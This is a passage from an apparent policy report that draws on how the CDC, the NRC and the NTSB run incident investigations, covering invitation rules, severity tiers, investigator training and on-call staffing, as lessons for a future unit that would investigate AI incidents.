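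The model was less accurate when cases rose quickly. On 6 January it estimated 249 cases in total, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 197 to 319. The provisional list had 223 cases for that date, and the eventual count was 424. The model still got the direction of the trend right, although it didn't detect the decline after the 13 and 14 January peak until 27 January. Most of the paper's authors work for the CDC or the state, but they checked the estimates against final case counts.

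The Reuters reporters Steenhuysen and Terhune found that in February the state asked the CDC Foundation, rather than the CDC, for extra people. The foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the agency, agreed to provide at least 12 specialists for several months. Linda Bell, the state epidemiologist, said that the CDC usually sends people for a few weeks, which did not meet the state's need for help with daily work such as contact tracing.

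Dan Jernigan, a former director of one of the CDC's infectious disease centers, suggested another reason. He said a request to the foundation "may be much more politically palatable" in a state whose leaders had criticized the CDC over COVID-19. When asked whether state officials had told her department not to request CDC staff, Bell replied that the department had determined its own needs. Both reasons may have played a part.

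The state did ask the CDC for investigators soon afterwards. On 4 March, Bell announced that the agency had approved the request and that three EIS officers would arrive the following week for up to two weeks, according to NTD's *CDC Experts Headed to South Carolina Amid Measles Outbreak* (2026). They were to study how measles had spread in schools, using outbreak data that Reuters said covered nearly 22 weeks. The CDC (2026) announced that by 9 March the officers were supporting the response and preparing to analyze data from North Carolina as well.

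They came too late to have much effect on the size of the outbreak. South Carolina had counted 990 cases by 3 March, and the final total was 997. The last case came on 15 March, and the state declared the outbreak over on 27 April, according to the South Carolina Department of Public Health's *DPH Announces End to Measles Outbreak in Upstate at 997 Cases* (2026). By then the department's investigators had made more than 1,670 calls and its staff had sent 2,294 quarantine letters.

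State officials credited quick investigations, quarantine and a rise in vaccinations. WTOP News' *South Carolina’s measles outbreak is over after sickening nearly 1,000 people* (2026) reported that the department's chief medical officer also thought the outbreak may have slowed partly because so many people had already been ill.

Researchers at Cornell University, who were not part of the official response, later compared the schools' vaccination rates with quarantine orders. They found that 13 of the 32 affected schools had needed more than one round of quarantine, according to CIDRAP's *Two new reports highlight obstacles to containing US measles outbreaks*. Average vaccination coverage was 77 percent in those schools and 86 percent in schools that needed only one round.

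### What the invitation rule costs

The South Carolina case shows how the rule can delay an investigation, but not that the delay made the outbreak worse. The CDC already had an epidemiologist in the state health department and had supplied testing support, clinical advice and vaccines. Bell's complaint about short deployments was reasonable, since three officers staying for two weeks could not have replaced 12 people working for months.

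Texas requested help earlier but still had a large outbreak. Local officials reported the first case on 29 January 2025, and CDC officers had arrived by 4 March, when there were nearly 170 cases, according to the CDC. The outbreak still reached at least 762 cases and killed two children. The two outbreaks spread in different communities, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of timing alone, but it is a reason to doubt that an earlier CDC team would have stopped South Carolina's outbreak.

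The delay probably mattered more for finding out how the outbreak began. South Carolina never identified the source of the first infections, and officials concluded that measles had been spreading before anyone reported a case. In October, investigators could have interviewed families while their memories were fresh, but the officers arrived in March and had to rely largely on what others had recorded.

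The case for local leadership is strongest where people distrust outsiders. CIDRAP noted that community members' reluctance to deal with health officials in West Texas hampered the investigation and probably left many cases unreported. Bell argued that the CDC could not supply people the affected community knew well. But local officials also had trouble. The department told Healthbeat that no church in South Carolina's Ukrainian- and Russian-speaking community agreed to host a vaccination event, although families generally cooperated with quarantine. A state's invitation secures its officials' cooperation, but the team may still have to win over the people it needs to interview.

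The CDC responds to slow requests mainly by placing staff in states before an emergency and offering help that does not require a visit. Its acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, also said publicly on 2 March that the agency was ready to send staff on request. All of this depends on the state's consent. The nowcasts, for example, would have been impossible if South Carolina had not shared its case lists.

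When one state is slow to invite the CDC, other states may suffer some of the harm. The United States has since lost its measles elimination status, according to the Associated Press's *Measles is no longer considered eliminated in the US and Mexico* (2026). No single outbreak explains that loss. It affects the whole country, though the decision to invite the CDC usually belongs to one state.

The host in an Epi-Aid is at least a public authority, rather than the company whose product may have caused harm. In 2012, 12 EIS officers helped investigate fungal meningitis in patients who had received contaminated steroid injections, and under the rules, the drug's manufacturer had no say in inviting them. An AI developer that invites outside investigators is more like the manufacturer than the state. A better parallel would be a state regulator inviting federal specialists to join its inquiry,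 provided the regulator has the legal power to obtain the developer's records.

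## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission matches the team to the severity of the event

The NRC can investigate a nuclear plant it licenses without being invited. It matches the team to how serious the event was or could have become. Its main weakness as an investigator is that it is also the regulator, so an inquiry into a plant's failures may uncover failures in the NRC's own inspections.

### From Three Mile Island to Davis-Besse

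After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the government had to assemble the main inquiries. John Kemeny chaired a commission for the president, and the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led an inquiry for the NRC. According to a later NRC study, both reports encouraged the use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different combinations of equipment failure and human error are to cause an accident. The NRC now uses this method to help decide which team to send.

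By 1985, NRC staff had proposed a permanent program for investigating incidents. Its first use appears to have been at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio that lost all its feedwater on 9 June 1985. Feedwater is the water a plant pumps into its steam generators to carry heat away from the reactor. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-50* (1985), one of the two main pumps developed a control problem while operators were already running the other by hand because of trouble with its automatic control.

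Both steam generators boiled dry, and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. According to the NRC, a relief valve opened and closed twice, then opened a third time and stayed open for some time, which made the recovery harder. A relief valve had also stuck open at Three Mile Island. The investigators' report, NRC's *Loss of main and auxiliary feedwater event at the Davis-Besse Plant*, describes several operator errors and extensive work by operators, some of it outside the control room.

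The NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official, ordered a team to the plant shortly after the event. NRC's *Transmittal of NUREG-1154 Regarding the Davis-Besse Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater* (1985) states that he acted under the "staff-proposed" program, so the procedure was still a draft when he used it. While the team was still working, the NRC gave other plants its preliminary facts but did not require them to do anything. It published the team's report in July and sent it to every reactor licensee on 5 August.

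The NRC then examined how the team had performed. In August, its office for operating data asked colleagues how to improve the program for future teams. *Lessons from the Davis-Besse Investigation Effort* (Denton, 1985) is the reply from the office that regulated reactors. The NRC's *Report of the independent Ad Hoc Group for the Davis-Besse incident* describes a separate panel's review of the team's mandate, its members' abilities, its results and what the staff did with the team's report.

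### The three levels

The rules are in Management Directive 8.3, which the NRC (2023) last revised in May 2023. *Volume 8*, the agency's index of oversight directives, lists that edition as active. The three levels were already in an edition that the NRC (2001) revised in March 2001.

| Team | Members | Who decides to send it | Examples of events that may call for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspection | One or more experts, generally from the NRC region where the plant is | The regional administrator | A lost or stolen weapon; a serious failure to carry out the emergency plan; an event likely to cause heightened public concern |
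| Augmented inspection team (AIT) | Regional experts, with others from headquarters, other regions or contractors | The regional administrator, after consulting two headquarters directors | Confirmed tampering with significant safety or security equipment; a radioactive release that exposes someone above the legal limit |
| Incident investigation team (IIT) | Experts without significant earlier involvement in licensing or inspecting the plant | The executive director for operations | A site area emergency; a breach of a safety limit in the plant's license; an intruder in the protected area; radiation exposure at five times the limit |

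The examples come from the NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), a manual chapter that applies the directive to power reactors. The directive has not changed since then, but some of these details may have, because the agency's 2026 list of inspection manuals includes a newer edition of the chapter, dated 28 May 2025 (NRC).

The NRC calls such yes-or-no tests deterministic criteria, because staff can apply them without calculating a probability. When an event meets one, officials consider sending a team but may decide against it. One criterion for an IIT covers events that are unusually complex, unique or poorly understood. It lets the agency send its strongest team before anyone can measure the danger, and a similar criterion would be useful for AI events for the same reason.

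Staff use another set of deterministic criteria to decide whether a reactor event needs a risk calculation. They make one if the event involved any of the following:

- operation outside the conditions for which engineers designed the plant
- a major deficiency in design, construction or operation that other plants may share
- significant damage to the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the fuel or the containment building
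- the loss of a safety function, or several failures in systems that were responding to an actual event
- other possible implications for similar plants
- significant and unexpected interactions between systems
- repeated failures of safety equipment or repeated deficiencies in operations
- questions about how well the company was running the plant

### How the NRC calculates the danger

For these events, analysts estimate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance that the event would have led to core damage given what had already failed and which equipment was out of service. Even if the core was undamaged, the estimate shows how much protection was left.

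| CCDP | Options |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | No additional inspection |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | No additional inspection, or a special inspection |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Special inspection or AIT |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | AIT or IIT |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | IIT |

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start, as it did in a test the month before. The repeated failure meets one of the criteria, so analysts calculate the risk. The other generator starts and the reactor is never in trouble, but they still count the chance that this generator might have failed. For simplicity, suppose core damage would have required three independent failures:

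- The working generator fails (a 2 percent chance).
- A steam-driven pump, which needs no outside power, also fails (5 percent).
- Workers cannot restore power in time (4 percent).

CCDP = 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.00004

This is 4 in 100,000, which falls in the band for a special inspection or an AIT. The region must involve headquarters at 1 in 100,000 or above, so the regional administrator would consult the two directors before choosing the type of inspection. A real calculation adds up many such chains of failures.

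If both generators had been working, each with a 2 percent chance of failing, the result would have been 8 in 10 million and the storm would not have justified a team. The estimate is also sensitive to weak data. If the pump's chance of failure were 20 percent, the CCDP would rise to 1.6 in 10,000, and the executive director would have to choose between an AIT and an IIT.

The bands overlap because officials have to decide before they have complete information. They can use the deterministic criteria and their confidence in the estimate to choose between neighboring levels. If a fault affects the containment building, analysts also estimate the probability of a large early release of radiation, for which the thresholds are one-tenth as high.

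According to a simpler account by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an advocacy group that monitors reactor safety, the NRC sends a special inspection team when an event may have raised the risk of core damage tenfold, an AIT when the increase may be a hundredfold, and an IIT when it may be a thousandfold.

The deterministic criteria are less precise. Regional staff told the NRC's inspector general that the criteria were too broad and subjective, and that terms such as "degraded condition" were confusing. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Processes for Deploying Reactive Inspection* (2023) warned that regions might therefore judge similar events differently. The auditors read 112 decision forms and found that 55 lacked adequate justification for at least one relevant "no" answer.

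The NRC agreed to improve its guidance. The December 2023 manual chapter lists events that generally need no evaluation, such as an uncomplicated reactor shutdown, and staff are expected to file each decision within about seven days. The agency also planned to review the directive's effectiveness every five years, starting in January 2025, according to *Status of Recommendations* (Erlanger, 2024).

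### How an incident investigation team works

The executive director selects an IIT from a roster of possible leaders and members who have passed formal training in incident investigation. The leader must be a senior NRC manager. The team has no fixed size because the experts it needs depend on the type of plant and what happened. The leader can also ask for consultants or contractors. Lawyers, a technical editor and administrative staff support the team, and stenographers from the NRC's licensing board transcribe its formal interviews.

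An IIT starts later than an NTSB go-team. It begins only when the plant is safe and stable and the NRC has ended any incident response of its own. NRC inspectors already on site help with the handover.

The team leader decides which equipment and areas the plant must leave untouched. This "quarantine" is harder to maintain at a reactor than at a crash site, because the plant may need some of the equipment to stay safe. The leader can therefore release items for maintenance or testing, and the NRC assigns staff to watch while the plant's engineers look for faults.

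The NRC usually secures the quarantine by agreement. The regional administrator can send the company a confirmatory action letter recording its promises, which can cover failed equipment, data preservation, troubleshooting rules and not restarting the reactor without the NRC's consent. An older NRC investigation manual contains a sample order as well as sample letters, presumably for cases in which the agency cannot rely on a promise. An AI developer asked to preserve evidence while its service is running would face a similar problem.

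The IIT has 45 days from its activation to deliver a final report to the commissioners and the executive director, who can extend the deadline. The NTSB's final reports take much longer. The IIT usually briefs the commissioners about a week after delivering its report, which normally becomes public on the day of the briefing. The company and NRC staff then comment on the report, and the executive director proposes follow-up actions for the commissioners to approve.

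A short deadline is more realistic because the NRC limits the team's task. The IIT establishes what happened and the probable cause, while other NRC officials assess whether the company broke NRC rules and decide when the reactor may restart. This separation is weaker than the NTSB's because the agency that interviews a plant's engineers can also penalize their employer.

### How often the NRC sends each team

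The NRC does not appear to publish a complete list of its IITs, but they are rare in recent records. The inspector general found that between January 2018 and July 2022 the agency recorded 112 evaluations of events at power reactors. These led to 10 special inspections and no AITs or IITs. The auditors found another 28 evaluations that staff had misfiled, three of which had led to special inspections.

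Altogether, about 9 percent of evaluations led to a team, or roughly three teams a year. An IIT roster can therefore go unused for years, which makes it hard for its members to stay in practice.

The NRC used to send teams more often. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which tracks the events that lead to these inspections, lists 14 for 2012. Its *Near Misses at US Nuclear Power Plants in 2015* (2016) counts 10 for 2015. One of the 10 was at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, where pressure-relief valves malfunctioned after a winter storm cut the power.

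Safer plants probably explain part of the decline. The advocacy group itself described the trend up to 2015 as encouraging, and the NRC reports that performance has improved since 2000. The NRC may also have become stricter about which events deserve a team, and the inspector general's criticism of the decision forms makes that hard to rule out.

When the NRC sends no team, it follows up through routine inspections, which it is now reducing. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, together with others made in 2025 or proposed, cut baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A mistaken decision not to send a team may therefore matter more than it used to.

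### Can a regulator investigate its own oversight?

The best-known example of this problem also occurred at Davis-Besse. In 2002, workers discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had developed over years while the NRC was inspecting the plant, so any full explanation had to cover why both the company and the inspectors missed it.

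The NRC set up a Lessons Learned Task Force, which reported on the agency's own failures as well as the industry's. The campaign group Greenpeace has published what it describes as an unedited version of the report from August 2002. The task force shows that a regulator can criticize itself, but it is weak evidence that the NRC would be as candid about a less widely known failure, because a corroded reactor lid was too conspicuous to ignore.

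The NRC has since had a similar problem at a smaller reactor, a test reactor run by NIST that had an accident in February 2021. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that from 2016 to 2020, NRC inspectors had looked at audit reports, procedures and records on moving fuel that contained signs of possible trouble, but did not identify the problems.

The directive contains several safeguards against bias. An IIT must consider whether the NRC's own actions before and during the event were timely and adequate. If the team runs out of time to do this, its leader can recommend a further study. Team members should not have played a significant part in overseeing the plant, and they report to the executive director rather than the regional office. The inspector general's staff can observe the team's work.

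For an event of extraordinary safety significance, the NRC can instead form an accident review group that reports to the commissioners, under a separate directive described in NRC's *Accident Investigation*. The executive director does not control this inquiry, which matters because he or she manages the staff who oversee the plants. In an IIT investigation, the executive director selects the members, approves the scope and later judges the team's effectiveness.

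The larger gap in independence is at the lower levels, because the strictest rules apply to the highest-level team, which the NRC almost never sends. Members of a special inspection or an AIT may have inspected or licensed the plant themselves, and they normally report to the regional administrator responsible for its routine oversight.

The regional administrator also decides whether to send a special inspection team. A region whose inspectors had overlooked a fault could avoid scrutiny by treating the event as minor. The inspector general did not report any such case, but outsiders would have struggled to find one because the NRC had published only one of the 140 decision forms. Managers told the auditors that publishing the forms might cause unnecessary fear. The auditors replied that many of the forms contained nothing sensitive and that people usually knew about the events already.

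Letting the regulator investigate still has advantages. Its staff know the plants, it can secure equipment quickly, and it can turn a finding into a binding requirement without persuading another agency. Most of these advantages would remain if someone independent checked the result, as the panel did for the Davis-Besse team in 1985. A government body that tested an AI model before its release would need a similar check if it later investigated an incident involving that model.

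## How investigators are recruited and trained

The CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) takes clinicians and scientists, mostly early in their careers, and trains them for two years on real cases. The NTSB mainly hires specialists who already know an industry and teaches them to investigate accidents. The NRC relies on its own inspectors and engineers, some of whom take extra training in incident investigation.

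### A residency for epidemiologists

Alexander Langmuir, a physician who had worked for New York State's health department, created the EIS, according to Schultz and Schaffner's *Alexander Duncan Langmuir* (2015). It began in 1951, during the Korean War, as a response to the threat of biological attack (CDC). Over the following decades, its officers worked on natural diseases, helping to eradicate smallpox and discover the microbe behind Legionnaires' disease. This work also kept them in practice for a possible attack, so the CDC had experienced investigators when someone mailed anthrax spores to American offices in 2001.

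According to the CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS)*, the agency modeled the program on a medical residency, in which new doctors learn by treating patients under supervision. Officers are employees with a salary and benefits.

Most applicants need a doctorate, though nurses can enter with a bachelor's degree. Clinicians must hold an active US license. Under the CDC's *Fellow Eligibility & Requirements*, a master's degree in public health isn't enough to qualify, but the agency strongly encourages clinicians to have one or a year of public health experience. Scientists from other disciplines can apply if they show an interest in public health problems. All applicants must be willing to move.

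The CDC chose 47 of 340 applicants for the class of 2025 and 40 of 274 for the class of 2026, about one in seven each time, according to its *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026). The first classes were all physicians. The 2026 class has 26 doctoral scientists, nine physicians, four veterinarians and one nurse, and their fields range from molecular biology to geography and exercise science.

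Classroom teaching and online courses make up only about 10 percent of the training, according to the CDC's *What Fellows Do*. New officers start with a one-month course in July on investigating outbreaks, analyzing data, evaluating surveillance systems, explaining risks to the public and working with state health departments. In October they spend a week on writing, presenting and dealing with reporters. Another week the following August covers leadership and scientific writing. Officers also attend monthly training sessions and present their work at an annual conference.

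The rest of the training is supervised work, built around nine "core activities of learning." Officers take part in field investigations, carry out epidemiological analyses and evaluate a system for tracking disease. The other six are forms of communication, such as journal articles, short public health updates, scientific talks and explanations for a general audience. This emphasis suits officers, who work at a state's invitation and have to persuade its officials.

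Supervisors are usually EIS alumni. In July 2025, 53 of the 95 officers worked at the CDC and 42 worked for state, local and tribal health departments or other partners. The CDC is posting more officers to the field, with 26 of the 47 in the class of 2025 compared with 16 of 48 the year before.

### Where EIS graduates go

The EIS had 4,175 alumni by February 2026. The CDC reports that roughly 90 percent of graduates continue in public health-related jobs, a category much broader than outbreak investigation. An August 2026 update gives 88 percent for recent graduates, while an earlier CDC page, *How We Serve*, gave 97 percent. Job cuts may explain part of the decline. Many of the probationary workers the CDC dismissed in 2025 had recently come from its fellowships, according to CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program*.

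The main published evaluation of alumni careers is *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*, by So, Winquist and colleagues (2022). They matched the program's records against lists of people who had held five kinds of post, mostly between 2000 and 2016. Of the 353 people they identified, 185 (52 percent) were alumni.

| Post | People who held it | EIS alumni | Share |
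|---|---|---|---|
| CDC director (1953–2016) | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Director of a CDC center | 50 | 29 | 58% |
| State epidemiologist | 175 | 61 | 35% |
| Resident adviser to a training program abroad | 48 | 27 | 56% |
| Career epidemiology field officer | 78 | 70 | 90% |

The overall share depends heavily on the last row, career field officers. These are CDC epidemiologists posted to state and city health departments, and the evaluation describes them as less senior than the CDC's directors. Without that row, alumni held about 42 percent of the places in the table (121 of 285, counting people once for each type of post they held).

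Most of the authors worked for the CDC, and they chose the five posts partly because the records were easy to obtain. They had no career histories for alumni in general, so they could not calculate what proportion become leaders. *A scoping review on how field epidemiology training programs are addressing regional and global health priorities* found the same gap for similar programs worldwide.

The evaluation also can't separate the effect of training from that of selection. A program that accepts one in seven well-qualified applicants would probably produce many leaders even if it taught them little. Similarly, 40 of the 61 alumni who became state epidemiologists had spent their fellowship in a state or local health department. Those postings may have led them into state careers, or people who already wanted such careers may have preferred them.

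EIS alumni give the CDC a network in state health departments that it would struggle to build in an emergency. More than a third of current state epidemiologists once served as EIS officers, as did 44 percent of state public health veterinarians. The official who decides whether to request an Epi-Aid has therefore often been on one, and knows what the team can do and what data it will need. This network is looser than a roster because alumni are not required to stay on call after the fellowship. The total number of alumni also includes many people who have retired or died, since it goes back to 1951.

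### How the NTSB turns specialists into investigators

Dana Schulze managed reliability and safety engineers at an aircraft manufacturer before she joined the NTSB as a rank-and-file investigator. She later became its director of aviation safety, overseeing 84 investigators. In a pandemic-era interview with Aerospace America, she described leaving management to become an investigator as "going backward," but said she couldn't see how she would have led the office as well without learning the work from the bottom.

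A reliability engineer who joins the NTSB already understands how aircraft parts fail. The NTSB has to teach her how to document wreckage, run a group that includes the manufacturer's own staff, and write findings that will withstand criticism from every party.

The NTSB does not appear to publish a minimum number of years before someone can lead a major investigation, but it does look for experience with particular tasks. The questionnaire for one vacancy, NTSB's *Senior Aviation Accident Investigator (IIC)* (2025), asks applicants to rate themselves on more than 40 tasks, including leading a group of specialists in an airline or commercial space accident, managing evidence and proprietary information under the party system, running a hearing and drafting safety recommendations. It also asks about their knowledge of how large aircraft are designed and certified. Few people could have done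 most of this without working on several major investigations.

Formal training has been a weaker part of the NTSB's system. After a series of airline crashes stretched the agency's resources, its chairman requested a study from RAND. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), the resulting report, recommended more training opportunities for staff. In 2001 the agency signed a 20-year lease with George Washington University for a training center in Ashburn, Virginia, which opened in August 2003, according to NTSB's *Training Center*. The building also had a secure laboratory, where investigators examined the complete wreckage of a Cessna 208 in 2004.

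Students liked the courses, but the center lost money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that general appropriations had covered shortfalls of about $6.3 million in fiscal year 2004 and $3.9 million in 2005. Most NTSB staff training still took place outside the center and cost only about $1 million a year. The NTSB had 203 investigators and technical staff at the time, too few to fill the center, and outsiders could find similar courses elsewhere.

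The training center was mostly empty in fiscal 2006, with a utilization rate of 10 percent, but the NTSB had raised that rate to 80 percent by 2009. Dillingham (2009) told a Senate subcommittee in *National Transportation Safety Board* that the center still ran a deficit of about $1.9 million that year. He also reported that the agency had drafted a training plan setting out the core competencies investigators need, and that two of its offices had developed core curricula. The plan and curricula came more than 40 years after the NTSB was created, which suggests that investigators had learned mostly from colleagues and from their cases.

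In March 2022 the center still offered a two-week online introduction to aircraft accident investigation for $3,675 (NTSB's *AS101 Aircraft Accident Investigation*). The center closed in January 2023, and the NTSB no longer trains outsiders.

New investigators now attend NTSB Fundamentals, an introductory program for all recruits that also teaches investigators how to deal with the media and stay safe at accident sites. According to NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), 59 employees attended it in fiscal year 2025. For technical subjects such as helicopter accidents, the agency uses the Transportation Safety Institute, which runs a national school for aircraft accident investigators. The institute belongs to the Department of Transportation, from which Congress separated the NTSB in 1974. Sharing a school compromises independence much less than sharing a chain of command, and it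 costs much less than running an underused building. An AI unit would almost certainly be smaller than the NTSB, so it would have even less reason to build its own school.

New inspectors at the NRC study reactor technology and NRC procedures, accompany experienced colleagues on inspections and go before an oral board to qualify. Those on the incident investigation roster also take formal training for that role. Inspectors see working plants all year, so they know what normal operation looks like. But routine inspection mostly tests whether a plant meets its requirements, and an investigator may have to explain an event at a plant that met them.

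### What a fellowship buys, and what experience buys

A fellowship is a slow way to produce investigators. Applications for the EIS class of 2027 closed on 19 June 2026, with interviews planned for September, according to the CDC's *Applying to be a Fellow*. Those officers will start in July 2027 and finish in mid-2029, three years after they applied. The NTSB's 2025 vacancy for an investigator-in-charge (IIC) was open for less than two weeks. This comparison makes the NTSB look faster than it is, because anyone who could fill the post already had years of training from industry and earlier investigations.

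The NTSB could recruit from aviation's large manufacturers, airlines and unions. In a newer field, few people may have both the technical knowledge and the investigative experience that the IIC questionnaire describes. A fellowship can train such people, but only if experienced investigators are available to supervise them. The EIS has had 75 years to develop supervisors, while a new program would have to borrow its first ones from other organizations.

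The EIS also needs a new class every year because about half its officers leave each summer. The classes of 2022 and 2023 together had 172 officers, according to the CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update*. The classes of 2024 and 2025 had 95, a fall of 45 percent, and the classes of 2025 and 2026 will have 87 if everyone stays. Smaller classes immediately reduce the number of people available for outbreaks and, for decades afterwards, the number of alumni in state health departments.

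EIS officers' inexperience matters less in an Epi-Aid than it would in a go-team, because a state official already leads the investigation and the officers can call on CDC specialists in the disease. An IIC has to direct engineers from the manufacturer, stop the parties from arguing, and answer questions from members of Congress, sometimes in the same day. The NTSB's questionnaire covers all of these tasks. A manufacturer's chief engineer is more likely to accept instructions from someone who has done similar work for 20 years than from a recent doctoral graduate.

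The NTSB competes for such people with the companies it investigates. The 2025 IIC post was at GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, which leaves the agency limited room to match a private offer. Schulze said that almost everyone who joins does so for the mission. This is plausible, but she was describing people who took the job, and those who turned it down over pay might have answered differently. In fiscal year 2025, 34 people joined the agency and 58 left, but these figures don't show how much pay matters either, because the departures included retirements and a federal hiring freeze restricted recruitment.

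Industry experience can also create a conflict of interest. An engineer who spent 15 years at one manufacturer may recognize a design fault faster than anyone else, but may also have approved the design or be friends with the people who did. An agency that hires from a small industry therefore needs rules about which cases a recruit may work on. The EIS largely avoids this problem because most of its officers have no previous connection to the restaurant, hospital or drug company they investigate.

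### Which skills transfer between fields

The evidence suggests that investigators can apply their methods of inquiry fairly well in an unfamiliar field, but that their knowledge of where to look is much less useful there. Most of this evidence comes from what agencies teach and whom they send, rather than from tests of how well investigators perform outside their own field.

Interviewing is probably the easiest skill to transfer. *NTSB offers courses* (Wood, 2011) describes one two-day course that the NTSB taught in 2011 for investigators of transportation accidents in general. It concentrated on the cognitive interview, a technique that helps witnesses mentally return to the scene and describe it in their own words before the investigator asks detailed questions. Train drivers and pilots remember events in much the same way. The NTSB also uses the same human performance specialists for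 every mode of transport, which further suggests that interviewing skills transfer between modes.

The EIS offers broader evidence that people can apply the same methods of causal analysis to very different problems. In fiscal year 2025, its officers helped investigate severe reactions to an injected antibiotic in Alabama, an outbreak involving emerging drugs in Maryland, and the exposure of guests to bats at a lodge in Grand Teton National Park. In each case, investigators could define who counted as affected, find as many of those people as possible, and compare them with others to see what differed. A 2022 EIS officer also worked on chemical exposures after the train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. The NTSB investigated why the train had left the track, while health officials needed to find out what residents had been exposed to.

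The EIS teaches its officers the method and relies on supervisors, laboratories and local officials for much of the specialist knowledge, whereas the NTSB expects specialists to bring that knowledge to the job. An anthropologist can become a capable EIS officer within two years, but that training would not necessarily prepare them to lead the NTSB's examination of a jet engine.

Evidence-handling skills transfer only partly between fields. In any field, it is useful to record where an item came from, limit who touches it, and agree on any destructive test before running it. But investigators also have to know what evidence exists and how quickly it will disappear, which depends on the technology.

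The NTSB first investigated an unmanned aircraft after a US Customs and Border Protection Predator drone crashed about 100 yards from a house near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006. According to Schulze, staff first had to decide whether the drone counted as an aircraft at all, because the definition of an accident at the time assumed that someone had boarded. They then had to work out how to capture the flight logs from a control system on the ground. The NTSB changed its definition to include unmanned aircraft in 2010.

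Experienced crash investigators could still reason about causes, but they had no established procedure for obtaining the records. Schulze expected a similar difficulty with the small passenger aircraft that several companies were developing for cities. Some important data would be in a central network rather than in a recorder on one vehicle. The NTSB had begun asking NASA and the industry, before any accident occurred, how to capture that data. An AI investigator would face a similar difficulty at the start.

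The agency sends some investigators to learn inside a company for two weeks, in what it calls an externship, because nobody sells a ready-made course on investigating a vehicle that has barely entered service. Schulze called the placements "really effective," though she headed the office that arranged them. The placements also let the company's staff meet investigators before an accident. Investigators may learn to see the technology as its makers do, so placements at several competing companies would be safer than a long one at a single company.

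## How many people readiness takes, and what they do between emergencies

To keep one specialist ready to leave at any hour, a unit has to employ several, because people sleep, take leave and spend weeks on their last case. They also need useful work between emergencies. NTSB specialists work on more than a thousand smaller cases, EIS officers work for disease programs and health departments, and NRC investigators inspect operating plants.

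### Headcounts, budgets and caseloads

The NTSB asked Congress for $187 million for fiscal year 2027, including a one-time $42 million to move its headquarters. The remaining $145 million, for running the agency, is the same as the year before.

| | NTSB | EIS | NRC reactive teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 416 employees in September 2025; funding for 445 full-time equivalents requested for fiscal 2027 | 87 officers in the classes of 2025 and 2026, if everyone stays | No permanent team; members come from the regions and headquarters |
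| Yearly budget | $145 million, excluding the move | No figure in the CDC's annual update | Mostly the time of staff who have other duties |
| Investigators | 244 positions in the four investigative offices, including writers and support staff | All 87, under supervision | One or more experts for a special inspection, more for the higher levels |
| Cases | More than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and about 450 foreign ones | An average of 81 Epi-Aids a year from 2005 to 2014; at least 11 in fiscal 2025 | 13 special inspections between January 2018 and July 2022; no AITs or IITs |

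Another 49 NTSB positions are in the research and engineering office, which reads flight recorders and examines broken parts. The remaining 157, about a third of the agency, include Board members, lawyers, press officers, computer staff and the judges who hear pilots' appeals against the FAA.

Pay and benefits take up about 74 percent of the $145 million, and travel takes up $3.5 million, or 2.4 percent. A standing unit therefore costs nearly as much in a quiet year as in a busy one. The agency also has an emergency fund of just under $2 million for extraordinary costs, but it has used the fund for only one accident since 2000, the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in New York. It did not use the fund in fiscal 2025, even for the collision near Reagan National.

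Keeping the same number of people also costs more over time. The NTSB had about 400 employees in 2023, the same as 20 years earlier, according to Government Executive (2023). Its annual funding rose from $72 million to $129.3 million over that period, an increase of 80 percent before adjusting for inflation.

The CDC probably starts far fewer Epi-Aids than it used to. Between 2005 and 2014 it started nearly seven a month. The CDC numbers each one, and the Texas measles investigation, which officers had joined by early March, five months into fiscal 2025, was number 5. If it assigns the numbers in order, it was starting about one a month. The highest number among its published examples from that fiscal year is 11, but the examples are only a sample, so the total may be higher.

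### Filling one seat

A full-time employee is scheduled to work 2,080 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Subtracting 11 federal holidays, 20 days of leave, 5 sick days and 5 training days leaves 1,752 working hours.

8,760 ÷ 1,752 = 5

A desk that someone must occupy day and night, such as a seat in an operations center, therefore needs five people.

Keeping someone on call takes fewer people, because that person can sleep at home and work on other cases during the day. If each specialist is on call one week in four, the specialty needs four people, each on call for 13 weeks a year.

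Thirty-six people are enough to keep one NTSB aviation team ready all year, with four for each of the team's eight specialties and four for the role of investigator-in-charge (IIC). The NTSB's annual running costs are about $326,000 per full-time employee, including rent, computers and support staff, so the 36 would cost roughly $11.7 million a year.

Four people is a tight minimum for an on-call rotation. If one is at an accident and another is on leave, the other two are each on call every second week. The specialty with the fewest people also limits how many teams the unit can send. An agency with dozens of investigators at home might still be unable to send a complete second team because its only available meteorologist went with the first.

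A rotation takes up much of a small office's staff. The NTSB's highway teams have an investigator-in-charge and five other investigators, who cover vehicles, roads, human performance, survival and the trucking or bus company. Four people for each role would fill 24 of the highway office's 37 positions, leaving 13 for editing reports, managing the office and all other work. The NTSB bases these investigators in seven states and Washington, D.C., which reduces travel time but not the number of people a rotation needs.

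### When every team is away

Whether one team is enough depends on how often it leaves and how long it stays away. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang solved the same problem for telephone exchanges in 1917. In his version, a call fails if it arrives when every line is busy.

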